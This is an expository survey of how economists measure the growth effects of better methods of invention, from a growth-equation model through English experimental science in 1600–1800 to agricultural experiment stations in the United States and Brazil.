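# Inventions of Better Methods of Invention and Their Measured Effect on Growth

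## What a method of invention is and how its effect on growth is measured

A method of invention is a technique, tool or institution that changes how fast or how well people produce new inventions. Examples include controlled experiments, agricultural experiment stations, statistical trials, company research laboratories, peer review of papers and grant applications, and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). For decades, economists and historians have used data to try to determine whether better methods have sped up invention, and by how much.

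The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave the idea its best-known wording in the chapter "The Nineteenth Century" of *Science and the Modern World* (1925), where he wrote that the century's greatest invention "was the invention of the method of invention". As evidence, he noted that writing took about a thousand years to develop and the steam engine about a hundred, but that in the nineteenth century the process became "quick, conscious, and expected". He argued that a scientific idea needs a long period of design work before it becomes an invention. He said that people had learned to do this work by attacking one difficulty after another, and that German technical schools and universities trained professionals to do it without waiting for a genius. Whitehead did not try to measure the gain.

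A method of invention is a procedure that people use to produce further inventions. Breeders, for example, use the hybrid breeding of corn to produce one improved variety after another. The economist Zvi Griliches described it in 1957, as Evenson and Kislev (2005) recall, as the "invention of a method of invention". An ordinary invention, such as a railway, adds to output once, through its own use, in this case by making transport cheaper. The effect of a method is potentially much larger and much harder to trace, because it comes through everything that people later invent with it. Some technologies can be either kind, depending on their use. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern distinguish robots that automate existing work from deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data), which they think could serve as a general-purpose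 method of invention.

### From research effort to income

Because nobody observes a method's effect on economic growth directly, economists trace it through a series of steps. Research effort produces papers and patents, these raise the economy's level of technology, and better technology raises income per person. The evidence gets weaker with each step.

Research effort is measured as either the number of researchers or research spending divided by a researcher's wage. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses the second measure. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year, where a researcher earns $100,000, counts as 100 effective researchers, even if it spends part of the money on equipment. Dividing by the wage keeps a general rise in pay from being counted as a rise in effort. It also gives less weight to less talented recruits, as long as employers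 pay them less.

Papers and patents come with dates, places and names, so it is fairly easy to compare their numbers between groups of researchers. But they are an imperfect record of ideas, because many useful ideas are never patented, and both the patent office's standards and firms' reasons for filing change over the decades. A rise in the number of patents may therefore reflect more ideas or only a change in standards or filing habits.

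The usual measure of an economy's level of technology is total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour, capital and land. Statisticians cannot observe it, so they calculate its growth as the part of output growth that growth in the inputs does not explain. The essay *Draft for comment* recounts how Robert Solow first did this in the 1950s for the United States between 1909 and 1949. He attributed 87.5 percent of the growth in output per worker to technical factors and 12.5 percent to capital. The unexplained part also includes the effects of better organisation and the movement of workers into better jobs, as well as any error in measuring the inputs.

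Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, roughly estimates how much US growth comes from ideas. Income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950. More schooling and a larger share of people in work account for about 0.7 points of that, which leaves 1.3 points of productivity growth. Jones tentatively attributes 0.3 points to better use of talent, warning that this number is very uncertain, and the remaining 1 point to ideas. By these estimates, a method that raised the flow of ideas by a tenth across the whole economy would at first add 0.1 points to annual growth. Ordinary swings in growth from one decade to the next would easily hide that increase.

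The link from research to patents can also change separately from the link from patents to growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) examined each link in US firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per research dollar rose, and the relation between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker held steady, while growth from other sources weakened. Bloom and his co-authors start from much the same national picture, rising research and flat growth, but conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, meaning that sustaining the same rate of improvement takes ever more research effort. The two readings have different implications for methods of invention, and growth data alone cannot show which is right. Fort's group does not present its estimates as causal and acknowledges that ideas outside the patent system might behave differently.

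Studies of research programmes often skip intermediate steps and compare money spent with money gained. They report an internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which a project's benefits would exactly repay its costs, or a benefit-cost ratio, the present value of the benefits divided by the present value of the costs. A project that costs $100 now and yields $10 every year for ever has an internal rate of return of 10 percent. If future money is discounted at 5 percent a year, the benefits are worth $200 today and the ratio is 2. Neither number measures an effect on growth, since a tiny programme can have a high rate of return and barely change the economy.

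### The missing comparison

The main difficulty at every link is estimating the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the method. People do not adopt methods at random. A state may found a research station because its farming is already prospering, and a firm may open a laboratory because it sees a market it can win. Comparing outcomes before and after adoption mixes the method's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in the same years.

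One way around this is to measure the improvement in places that got the method and subtract the improvement over the same years in similar places that did not. The estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the method arrived, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

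Lotteries and score cut-offs give better evidence when someone hands out a scarce resource. If a funder scores applications and funds those above a line, the applicants just above and just below it are nearly alike, so a later gap in their output is probably due to the money. A lottery among applicants gives a cleaner comparison. A cut-off, however, measures the effect only for applicants near the line and gives little evidence about what would happen if the funder stopped scoring applications.

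In a randomized trial, researchers decide by chance who gets the new method. This is the strongest design for establishing cause. Such trials tend to be small and short, and they usually measure completed tasks or papers rather than effects on national income.

All of these designs share a weakness because ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same one at the same time. For this reason, Jones warns against explaining a country's growth by its own researchers, since Luxembourg and Singapore grow largely on ideas from elsewhere. A study understates a method's effect if the benefits spread to the comparison group, and overstates it if the method only draws good researchers away from that group. The world as a whole has no comparison group. Estimating a method's effect on growth from its measured local effect therefore requires a model.

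### The growth equation

The model that most of this literature uses has one central equation, here in the form that Jones gives it, with the method term written out:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate of technology equals a method term, times research effort raised to a power, times the existing level of technology raised to a negative power.

- A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity.
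- α (alpha) is how productive research is for a given amount of effort and a given level of technology. A better method of invention raises it.
- S is research effort.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplication, when researchers chase the same discovery. At λ = 1, twice the effort produces twice the growth. At λ = 0.75, a value that Bloom and colleagues try as a check, it produces about 1.7 times as much.
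- β (beta) sets how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 3, roughly what Jones infers for the US economy, a doubling of technology cuts the growth from a given research effort to an eighth.

Research productivity is the growth in technology per unit of research effort, or the left side of the equation divided by S. It depends on both α and A. Better methods raise it and the accumulation of past discoveries lowers it, so it can fall for decades even while methods are improving.

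Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, illustrates β by describing technology as a staircase on which each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before. People can keep climbing one step a century if the number of inventors doubles every century, but if that number stops growing, each step takes twice as long as the last. Steady growth in technology therefore depends on growing research effort. In the equation, technology's steady growth rate is λ times the growth rate of effort, divided by β. With λ at 1, β at 3 and effort growing by 4.5 percent a year, technology grows by 1.5 percent a year.

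A discovery can also help research by opening a better set of possibilities to search. This is called recharge. α does not capture it, and in the equation it counteracts the drag from A^(−β). A faster search method, by contrast, works through the same set of possibilities sooner. The two are easy to confuse in data because both first appear as a burst of inventions.

The form of the equation is an assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the same form, then considers a variant in which growth depends on the logarithm of research effort and past discoveries do not slow growth.

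### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose that technology is growing by 1.5 percent a year, with β at 3 and research effort rising by 4.5 percent a year, and that a new method permanently doubles α. Growth immediately doubles to 3 percent. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and technology is now advancing faster, so growth starts to fall back toward 1.5 percent.

The equation implies that A^β, here the cube of technology, increases each year by β × α × S^λ. Doubling α doubles every later addition but leaves the existing stock unchanged. On the old path A^β would have grown by 4.5 percent a year, so the existing stock's share of it would have halved about every 15 years. A^β therefore ends up twice as high as it would have been, with half of the gain arriving in about 15 years. Technology itself ends up higher by a factor of the cube root of 2, or about 26 percent, and its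 growth returns to 1.5 percent a year.

If β is 0, so that past discoveries do not slow growth, and research effort is constant, the same doubling of α permanently raises growth from 1.5 to 3 percent.

| Years after α doubles | Growth per year, β = 3 | Technology above old path, β = 3 | Growth per year, β = 0 | Technology above old path, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
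| 5 | 2.5% | 6% | 3.0% | 8% |
| 15 | 2.0% | 14% | 3.0% | 25% |
| 30 | 1.7% | 20% | 3.0% | 57% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 24% | 3.0% | 112% |
| Eventually | 1.5% | 26% | 3.0% | no limit |

When β is 3, the method has a level effect, which means it raises output once and leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. When β is 0, it has a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate. The two cases are hard to tell apart after five years, and many studies of a new method are shorter than that.

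How long the boost lasts depends heavily on β. Jones calculates that after a jump to 2 percent, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway back to a long-run rate of 1 percent if β = 3, and 203 years if β = 0.2, the value he reports for computer chips. Over a human lifetime, a level effect that takes two centuries to play out is much the same as a growth effect.

Level effects can also be large. By Jones's accounting, more than 80 percent of US growth in income per person since 1950 came from changes that can have only level effects in the long run, such as more schooling and a larger share of people in research. In an earlier paper, Jones (2002) showed that a series of such changes can produce a steady growth rate above the long-run rate for as long as the series continues. A succession of new methods could do the same. In the equation, with β at 3, if better methods raise α by 1.5 percent every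 year, growth is half a percentage point higher for as long as the improvement continues.

Compounding returns are a stronger effect, in which each improvement to the process of discovery makes the next one easier by enough that progress accelerates. With β at 3 and a fixed research effort, this would require every 1 percent gain in technology to raise α by more than 3 percent. The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that AI able to improve AI would set off very rapid, self-reinforcing gains in capability. It is a claim that this condition will hold in AI research.

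Economists cannot estimate α and β separately from growth data alone. They observe how fast technology and research effort grow, and usually infer β by assuming that α is constant. If effort grows by 4.5 percent a year and technology by 1.5 percent, that assumption gives a β of 3. But if better methods had been raising α by 1.5 percent a year, the same data would imply a β of 4. Ideas would then be getting harder to find faster than the first estimate implied, with better methods offsetting part of the added difficulty. Only evidence about particular methods, from the places and years in which people adopted them, can help separate the two.

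## Experimental science in England, 1600 to 1800

Experimental science means testing ideas by deliberate trial, measuring the results and publishing them so that others can check and use them. During the seventeenth century, natural philosophers, as people who studied nature were then called, made this a regular practice in England and much of Europe. England is a good place to look for an effect on growth because its wage and population records allow productivity estimates back to 1250, and a catalogue of the books printed there between 1600 and 1800 lets researchers trace links between science and the trades.

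### What was new in practice

Craftsmen had always improved things by trial and error. In the 1750s the engineer John Smeaton instead built small working models of waterwheels, measured the power they delivered, and reported the results to the Royal Society in 1759. The economic historian Mokyr (2007), in *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic growth*, names Smeaton as one of the first to see that an engineer can test an improvement only by varying one component at a time. This is the principle of a controlled experiment, in which any change in the result is probably due to the one thing that was varied.

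The French mathematician Antoine Parent calculated from theory alone that a waterwheel could deliver at most 4/27 of the stream's natural force and should turn at a third of the stream's speed. Both figures were wrong, but most people who worked on the subject accepted them. Still, Parent had given engineers a definite claim to test, and their tests led to better theory. Traditional wheels converted about 30 to 40 percent of the water's energy into useful work, and the best later designs converted 60 to 80 percent, as Koschnick reports in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2026).

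Experiments of this kind depend on measurement, and instruments were improving quickly. In *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions*, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2020) trace the accuracy of observatory clocks and of instruments for measuring angles from the Middle Ages to the early nineteenth century. They put the gain at 10,000-fold in one passage and 100,000-fold in another. Even the lower figure implies an improvement of more than 2.5 percent a year over 350 years.

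Craftsmen and alchemists had often kept useful knowledge secret, but by the late seventeenth century natural philosophers were expected to publish their findings quickly and claim credit for being first. Specialists could then judge the findings, although journals did not generally referee papers formally until much later. Across Europe, the average number of learned periodicals rose from 21 in the first decade of the eighteenth century to 531 in the 1790s.

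A group of natural philosophers founded the Royal Society in London in 1660 to do experimental work together. They were following a programme that Francis Bacon had set out earlier in the century, in which organised experiment would lead to practical improvements. Robert Hooke prepared experiments for the society's meetings from 1662, so that members could see the results for themselves, and in 1665 its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, began publishing the *Philosophical Transactions*. According to Mokyr, the society lost its fascination with technology after 1700, and in 1754 William Shipley founded a separate body, the Society of Arts, to reward useful inventions.

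### When productivity began to grow

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate total factor productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. They find no growth before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Those rates are about 0.2 and 0.5 percent a year, compared with the 1.3 percent a year that Jones calculates for the United States since 1950.

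Reliable figures for national output do not exist for most of this period, so the working-paper version of Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) infers productivity from wages and population, which are better documented in English records. Because the amount of land was fixed, population growth left less land for each worker and pushed wages down. If wages fell by as much as population growth would predict, productivity had not changed, but if they fell by less, or rose, it must have increased.

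To apply this they need to know how strongly population affects wages. The Black Death of 1348 provides a test, because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unconnected with the economy. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives a figure of 0.70, and the rule is then:

growth in productivity = growth in wages + 0.70 × growth in population

Each term is a change in a logarithm. If the population doubles while wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by a factor of 2^0.70, or about 62 percent. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues cut England's population in half and wages rose substantially. Over the next 150 years, the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity had made little or no lasting gain. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

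The rates in the published abstract come from a fuller model, and the growth estimates after 1810 depend heavily on what the model includes.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% a decade | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, and land allowed to matter less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The economists prefer the last row. Before steam power, nearly all energy came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which needed land. Coal did not, and as it spread, a growing population pushed wages down less. They estimate that land's share in production fell by about half between 1760 and 1860. They count this as structural change, not productivity growth, which is why the figure drops from 16 percent to 5 percent.

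Growth seems to have begun before the Royal Society was founded. In every version of the model, 1600 is the most likely start date, but in the simplest version the probability that growth began before 1640 is only 60 percent, and the probability that it began before 1680 is 73 percent. The society's founding had no visible effect on growth, which in the simplest version was 3.2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 percent from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 percent from 1680 to 1810.

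Bouscasse and colleagues suggest several other causes that fit the timing. Printing with movable type had spread after 1450, and literacy rose with it. The Reformation led to the sale of monastic land and the arrival of skilled refugees. Foreign trade expanded, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. They also list a culture of progress through science, but say it is hard to pin down what such theories imply about timing. Their measure of productivity also reflects the effects of institutions and colonial exploitation, so it cannot separate these causes.

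### Mokyr's feedback thesis

Mokyr argues that experimental science may have kept growth going even if it did not start it. He divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which is about how nature works and includes catalogues of facts as well as scientific laws, and prescriptive knowledge, which is about how to do things, such as build a pump or breed sheep. In his account, the two developed separately for most of history, but during the eighteenth century each began to make the other more productive. Better theory guided inventors, while better instruments and puzzling practical results guided natural philosophers.

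Before 1750 people made many important inventions without knowing why they worked. Mokyr calls this a narrow epistemic base, a world of "iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science". Inventors who do not understand a device can improve it only slowly and at high cost, because they cannot tell in advance which changes will fail. Earlier bursts of invention, such as the one that produced the printing press and three-masted ship in the fifteenth century, therefore faded. The inventions of 1750 to 1800 could have gone the same way, with cotton machines and inefficient steam engines settling into fixed designs. In a 2021 essay Mokyr used Whitehead's phrase to describe what changed, writing that the Industrial Revolution marked the beginning of "the method of invention".

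In the growth equation, the thesis combines a rise in α, from experiment, with recharge, from new knowledge about nature. It does not imply compounding returns, because Mokyr calls a loop positive whenever more of one kind of knowledge makes work on the other more productive, even slightly.

Mokyr admits that the results came late, writing that "for many decades, the Enlightenment had little palpable impact on production". Science produced a few clear successes in the period, including chlorine bleaching, the lightning rod and the miner's safety lamp. The Scottish chemist William Cullen predicted that chemical theory would direct innovation in the practical arts, but as late as 1790 the best chemists could do little to help dyers who wanted to know why colours faded. Three leading French scientists published the chemical explanation of steel in 1786, but nobody used it to make cheap steel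 until the 1850s.

### A test on 300,000 titles

Historians have usually argued about this thesis from selected examples, and it is hard to know how typical those are. Koschnick tested it on the titles of 285,985 works in the English Short Title Catalogue from 1600 to 1800, together with short descriptions of patents from 1700 onward. English publishers of the time put a summary of about 55 words on the title page, so a title works much like an abstract. The central estimates use only works in relevant fields. Physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopedias represent propositional knowledge, while technical books, navigation, scientific instruments and patents represent prescriptive knowledge. After further restrictions, about 3,000 titles of each kind remain.

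Citations are not available for most of these works, so Koschnick measured novelty and influence from the wording of their titles. A language model trained on historical English turned each title into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for titles with similar meanings, and Koschnick then calculated two ratios.

- **Innovativeness** is a title's similarity to works that appeared in its field over the next 20 years, divided by its similarity to earlier works in the field. A high value means that the field moved towards the title after it appeared.
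- **Received spillover** is a title's similarity to the last 20 years of work in the other kind of knowledge, divided by the similarity of comparable earlier titles in its own field to that same work. A high value means that the author had drawn unusually heavily on the other side.

The test compares titles of the same year and field to see whether those that borrowed more were also more innovative. For practical works that drew on theory, the relation was negative before 1720, shifted over the next two decades, and was positive from 1740. Between 1760 and 1779, a doubling of the spillover measure was associated with a 10.6 percent higher innovativeness score. For theoretical works that drew on practice, there was no relation before 1740 and a positive one afterward, with a corresponding increase of 8.3 percent between 1760 and 1779. The early negative result is plausible because immature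 theory could mislead. For example, one early practical work proposed melting metal with a burning glass, which worked but could not be profitable.

The relation for patents became positive only in 1760 to 1779. It was strongest in engines, food, glass, metallurgy, mining, pottery and ships. Koschnick found no significant relation in textiles, the leading industry of the Industrial Revolution.

The same pattern could appear if authors in every field had begun to write in a more similar style. Koschnick therefore repeated the calculation with placebo fields that should have had no such effect, such as poetry, drama and prophecy, and none showed a rising relation. A harder test used all 44 of the catalogue's other subject classes. For 1760 to 1779, none had as strong a relation as the real pair. For 1740 to 1759, only medicine did, in one direction, and medicine arguably belongs to propositional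 knowledge anyway. The main results also held when a language model rewrote every title in a simplified style.

Koschnick also tested which new methods strengthened the link between borrowing and innovation, scoring each title by its closeness to lists of terms for precise measurement, experiment and observation, and Newtonian mechanics. Among practical works, drawing on theory was associated with more innovation when the title was close to the measurement terms. Among theoretical works, borrowing was associated with more innovation when the title was close to any of the three lists. When Koschnick tested all three together, only measurement still had a detectable effect for practical works, and only Newtonian mechanics for theoretical ones, both weakly. The vocabularies overlap too much for the titles to show what the scientific method contributed by itself.

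Between 1740 and 1779, practical works by Fellows of the Royal Society scored 8.7 percent higher on borrowing from theory than comparable works, and those by members of the Society of Arts scored 13.3 percent higher. Both societies may have admitted people who already read widely, so these differences do not show that membership caused the borrowing.

Koschnick describes the estimates as associations. They show that works combining theory and practice became more influential after about 1740, and the placebo tests make it unlikely that this is an accident of language. They do not show that borrowing made the works better, because an able author might both read outside the field and write books that others followed. The innovativeness score also records whether later works took up a topic, and a mistaken book can start a topic just as a correct one can. The score is noisy too, and its correlation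 with later citations of patents from 1720 to 1799 is only 0.02. Because the estimates compare titles from the same year, they cannot show how much knowledge grew in total. They also stop in 1780, a generation before the faster growth that the thesis is meant to explain.

### Inventors without science

Many historians have doubted that science mattered to the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen has made the best-developed case. As Kelly and Ó Gráda describe it, Allen examined the backgrounds of the major inventors and found that most were "active, stirring, and laborious men" with few connections to the learned world. Allen argues that inventing machines that saved labour and burned coal was profitable because British wages were high and coal was cheap. Earlier historians, including Peter Mathias and Rupert Hall in the 1970s, had argued that the science of the time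 was too undeveloped to have much direct effect. Clark (2012), in *Review Essay*, considers Mokyr's ideas-based account alongside recent "materialist" rivals and calls the timing, location and cause of the Industrial Revolution unsolved puzzles.

Ó Gráda (2016) observes in *Did Science Cause the Industrial Revolution?* that those who credit artisans usually point to textiles, while those who credit science point to steam power. Koschnick finds a relation in engines and none in textiles, which fits this division well.

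They also disagree about what counts as science. Allen's evidence is strong against the idea that inventors applied scientific theories or learned them from natural philosophers, but weaker against the idea that they used the scientists' way of working. Someone who knew no natural philosophers could still measure carefully and vary one thing at a time, and a method of invention consists of such practices. However, craftsmen had some of these habits before the Royal Society existed, and few inventors left records detailed enough to show where theirs came from.

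Kelly and Ó Gráda take a middle position, arguing that both camps wrongly assume natural philosophers and artisans were separate groups. The "mathematical practitioners" stood between them, teaching applied mathematics, writing textbooks in English, and making instruments for navigators, gunners and surveyors. Galileo earned part of his income this way. English printers produced hardly any applied mathematics books in the mid-sixteenth century, but more than 100 new titles a decade by the mid-seventeenth.

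Instrument makers and watchmakers, whose trades were closely related, gave industry a large supply of workers who could build complicated machines. Arkwright's spinning frame needed finely meshed gears and rollers, and Watt's steam engine needed elaborate valves. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton trade had taken so many of London's clock and instrument makers that few were left for ordinary business. Across 41 English counties, the supply of mechanically skilled craftsmen in the late eighteenth century accounts for much of the variation in industrial employment in 1831.

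The second contribution was the machine tool. In 1777 Jesse Ramsden built a lathe that cut very exact screws for marking the scales of navigational instruments. Between 1820 and 1840 British engineers used similar screws and gauges in heavy machines that cut iron parts for textile machinery. Planing machines reduced the cost of finishing a square foot of flat metal from 12 shillings (144 pence) by hand to one penny.

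Science contributed to growth indirectly. From the mid-seventeenth century, much of the demand for more exact instruments came from state observatories that wanted better star maps, and the techniques for making those instruments later proved useful for making looms. The rest of the demand came from navigation, war and surveying, and might well have produced many of the same skills without the Royal Society.

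### How much growth, and after how long

None of these studies measures the share of growth due to experimental science, but the productivity estimates give an upper limit if science is assumed to have caused the entire speed-up after 1810. That assumption is close to the economist Robin Hanson's view that networks of science caused the industrial acceleration. On the preferred estimates, growth rose from 2 to 5 percent a decade, so science would have made productivity about 16 percent higher in 1860 than it would otherwise have been. If the spread of coal is counted as productivity growth, the rise is from 3 to 16 percent a decade, and science would have made productivity 80 to 90 percent higher.

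The case for science is strongest for the steam engine, and if science helped to create it, the higher ceiling is the more relevant one. The true figure must be well below either ceiling, because cheap coal, high wages, artisan skill and trade also contributed. There is little reason to credit the experimental method with any growth before 1740, since practical works that drew on theory did no better than others, and often did worse.

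The lag was long on any reading. Eighty years passed between the founding of the Royal Society in 1660 and the point at which borrowing between theory and practice began to be associated with more innovation. Mokyr sees productivity rising after 1830, roughly 90 years after that point and 170 years after the Society's founding, and living standards responding by 1850. Bouscasse and colleagues set the date of the second speed-up in productivity growth at 1810 in advance, so their model does not confirm it. Individual transfers were somewhat faster, taking about 50 years from Ramsden's lathe to the machine tools of the 1820s and 1830s, and 70 from the French paper on steel to cheap steel.

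England's growth rose in steps over more than two centuries. A single rise in α, with steadily growing research effort, would have made growth jump and then fade. But the method kept improving during that time, and both the number of people using it and the stock of knowledge they could draw on grew. Without a measure of English research effort for the period, economists cannot tell how much of the rise came from each.

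## Agricultural experiment stations

Most experimenters in eighteenth-century England worked for themselves, and their trials usually did not outlast them. An agricultural experiment station makes this work permanent. It is a farm with fixed plots where salaried scientists test crops, fertilisers and methods of cultivation year after year and must publish the results for farmers. A single farmer has little reason to pay for this, since a trial can take decades and neighbours can copy the result for free, so most of the money has come from rich landowners and governments.

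The oldest station still operating is Rothamsted, north of London. In 1843 John Bennet Lawes, a landowner who had begun selling artificial fertiliser, hired the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert to run field trials on the family estate. They divided a field into strips, gave each a different fertiliser or none, grew wheat on all of them and weighed the harvests. Because each strip kept its treatment every year, the effects of good and bad weather averaged out, and slow changes such as soil exhaustion became visible. Strips also differ in their natural fertility, a problem the statistician Ronald Fisher took up at Rothamsted in the 1920s. By the 1960s Britain's Agricultural Research Council ran about forty stations, with Rothamsted as its specialist in field trials, according to *Donald Arthur Preece* (2014), a memoir of a statistician who worked there.

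The United States built a station in every state. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave the states federal land to support what are now called land-grant colleges, which would teach agriculture and engineering. The University of Illinois laid out its Morrow Plots in 1876, now the oldest continuous farm experiment in North America, according to the National Institute of Food and Agriculture's *Celebrating Hatch Act Agricultural Experiment Stations*. Twelve states had founded stations by 1887, when Congress passed the Hatch Act and gave each state $15,000 to run one under its agricultural college.

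The early stations did less research than Congress had intended. Kantor and Whalley (2012), in *Private Gains from Public University Research*, recount that college presidents diverted the money to teaching, while farmers pressed the scientists for immediate answers. In the Adams Act of 1906, Congress doubled the funding and reserved the new money for original research. In 1914, under the Smith-Lever Act, it began paying for extension agents, who lived in farming counties and demonstrated new practices. Location also mattered because a result from one soil and climate may not hold in another. By 1893, farmers in dry western Kansas were demanding stations of their own, according to a history by K-State Research and Extension.

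### Farms near a station and farms far away

Most states had chosen their college sites before Congress funded the stations, for reasons unrelated to the new research money. Kantor and Whalley (2019), in *Research Proximity and Productivity*, used this to estimate how much a farm gained from being close to a station.

Kantor and Whalley measured how the difference between counties near the colleges and counties farther away changed once the stations opened. Comparing the two groups only after the opening would have overstated the stations' effect, because the near counties already had higher farm output and more valuable land in 1880. Their method assumes that the two groups would have kept pace without the stations. The data came from the farm censuses and covered the Northeast, the Midwest and Texas.

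Being near a new permanent station raised land productivity, or farm output per unit of land, for about 20 years. The advantage then shrank and is now largely absent. In *Research and Regional Development*, a conference draft, Whalley and Kantor (2013) estimated that land one standard deviation closer to a station (a typical variation in distance) became 36 percent more productive after 20 years, or about 1.5 percent a year. In their draft the advantage disappeared 30 to 50 years after the stations opened.

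The gap between near and far counties can fade even if the gains from research last. Three very different histories would produce the same gap. The figures here are invented, except for the 36 percent, and productivity in every county starts at 100.

| History | Near, year 20 | Far, year 20 | Near, year 50 | Far, year 50 | Gap, year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gains wear off | 136 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
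| The gains last and spread to all farms | 136 | 100 | 136 | 136 | 0 |
| The gains spread and research keeps adding more | 136 | 100 | 180 | 180 | 0 |

Kantor and Whalley favour the explanation that farms far from the stations caught up because knowledge began to travel farther. In the 1890s a farmer learned from a station mainly by visiting it, hearing its staff lecture or watching a neighbour who had done so. Later an extension agent could bring the same advice to a distant county, and cars and telephones made it easier to seek out. If they are right, distance had held down the return on public research in the early decades.

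The timing fits, since the extension service began 27 years after the Hatch Act and cars reached farms in the same period. But Kantor and Whalley date the treatment of every county from the 1880s, so a station's age rises in step with the calendar year, and other changes in American farming during those decades could partly explain the pattern. In a further draft in *University Research and Regional Development*, Whalley and Kantor (2014) found that being near a station still helps where stations concentrated on basic research and farmers were not using the most advanced technology. This suggests that distance still matters where new knowledge is hard to absorb. It could also mean that stations doing basic research kept producing useful results for longer than the others. The best evidence against the wearing-off explanation is that American farm productivity kept rising for most of the twentieth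 century, long after the local advantage had begun to shrink, although stations were not the only source of that rise.

The local estimate shows that a one-off advantage to particular places lasted a few decades, but not whether the stations had a level effect or a growth effect on farming as a whole.

### Counties that nearly got a college

Colleges may have gone to places with better prospects, so *Local Effects of Land Grant Colleges on Agricultural Innovation and Output* (Andrews 2021) compares the counties that won a college with the runners-up, before and after the choice. It uses 29 land-grant colleges whose locations were decided nearly by chance. In 1883, for example, the Dakota legislators could not agree on sites for their new institutions and drew lots, and Fargo got the agricultural college ahead of Jamestown and Bismarck. Florida's board chose Gainesville over Lake City by six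 votes to four.

Counties that won a college later produced about 70 percent more patents a year than the runners-up. Agricultural patents rose by only about 9 percent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Patents are a poor measure of agricultural invention here because no American law protected new plant varieties when the colleges opened, so Andrews also used a government report on the origins of 227 wheat varieties. A runner-up county had about a 0.4 percent chance of introducing a new variety in any year, compared with about 2 percent for a county with a college.

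Farm output showed no clear response. The central estimate is a 10 percent gain in the value of output per acre, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 percent to a rise of about 39 percent. When Andrews used only census years, the estimate for yields shrank and the estimate for total farm output turned negative.

Andrews considers two explanations. The improvements may have spread across each state so quickly that the runners-up, typically about 110 kilometres away, gained as much as the winners, which would agree with Kantor and Whalley's account of the later decades. Or the improvements may have been of little use. Land-grant research produced about 30 percent of the wheat varieties introduced between 1862 and 1919, but farmers planted them on only 10 percent of the wheat acreage. The most popular variety, Turkey wheat, covered almost 30 percent of the acreage, and immigrants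 from Russia had probably brought it to Kansas in the 1870s.

The wheat evidence is weaker than it looks. The report's compilers may have recorded unsuccessful varieties more fully when a station had bred them, and measuring acreage by breeder leaves out the stations' work in spreading other people's varieties. For example, researchers from the Ohio station found the Wyandotte variety growing on a local farm. Andrews calls the conclusion highly preliminary, and the data end in 1922, only 35 years after the Hatch Act.

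Kantor and Whalley measure how farm output falls with distance from a college across all counties, while Andrews compares places that were equally suitable for a college. If states put colleges on their best farmland, where farmers could make the most use of new research, output near the colleges would grow faster partly because of the land. Andrews finds a similar pattern over time, with the difference in output largest in the first decades and gone after about 50 years, but the difference is small and statistically insignificant.

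It is also unclear how much of the rise in patents had to do with farm research. Andrews found that counties that won other kinds of college gained at least as many patents as those that won land-grant colleges. Only the number of wheat varieties rose more with land-grant colleges. For the earliest land-grant colleges, the lead in patents appeared after the Hatch Act and widened after the Second World War, when federal research money grew. Most of these estimates are imprecise, however.

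### Embrapa and Brazil's farms

In 1973 Brazil's government founded Embrapa, a public research corporation, to develop farm technology suited to local conditions. Embrapa opened centres across the country, including in regions with little research or farming, and trained scientists to staff them. Its researchers worked out how to treat the acidic soils of central Brazil and bred hundreds of crop varieties, among them the first soybeans that could grow in the tropics.

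Akerman, Moscona and colleagues (2026), in *Public R&D Meets Economic Development*, measured the effect of new public research centres in Brazil by comparing the growth of farm productivity in municipalities that were ecologically similar to a centre with growth in those that were not, using censuses from 1960 to 2017. They judged similarity by climate, terrain and soil, because a municipality could use a centre's results only if its conditions were similar, regardless of how far away it was.

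Productivity rose in municipalities that resembled the site of a new centre, and it had not been rising faster there before the centre opened. The gain appeared in the crops that Embrapa worked on and was zero in other crops, so roads or general development are unlikely to explain it. Fewer than 1 percent of the other plausible orders in which Embrapa could have opened its centres produced a simulated effect as large as the real one. Embrapa had little effect in its first decade. The long-run gain from a new centre was 30 to 40 percent larger than the gain within ten years.

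To extend the municipal results to the whole country, Akerman and colleagues modeled how research in one place helps farms in another and calculated what would have happened if public research had stayed at its initial level. They estimate that Embrapa raised Brazil's farm productivity by 110 percent, or 39 percent of all the growth since 1970. The increase averages around 1.6 percent a year over about 45 years. At its peak Embrapa cost about 1 percent of agricultural output, and the benefit-cost ratio was 17. The costs include failed projects, which studies of a single successful crop leave out.

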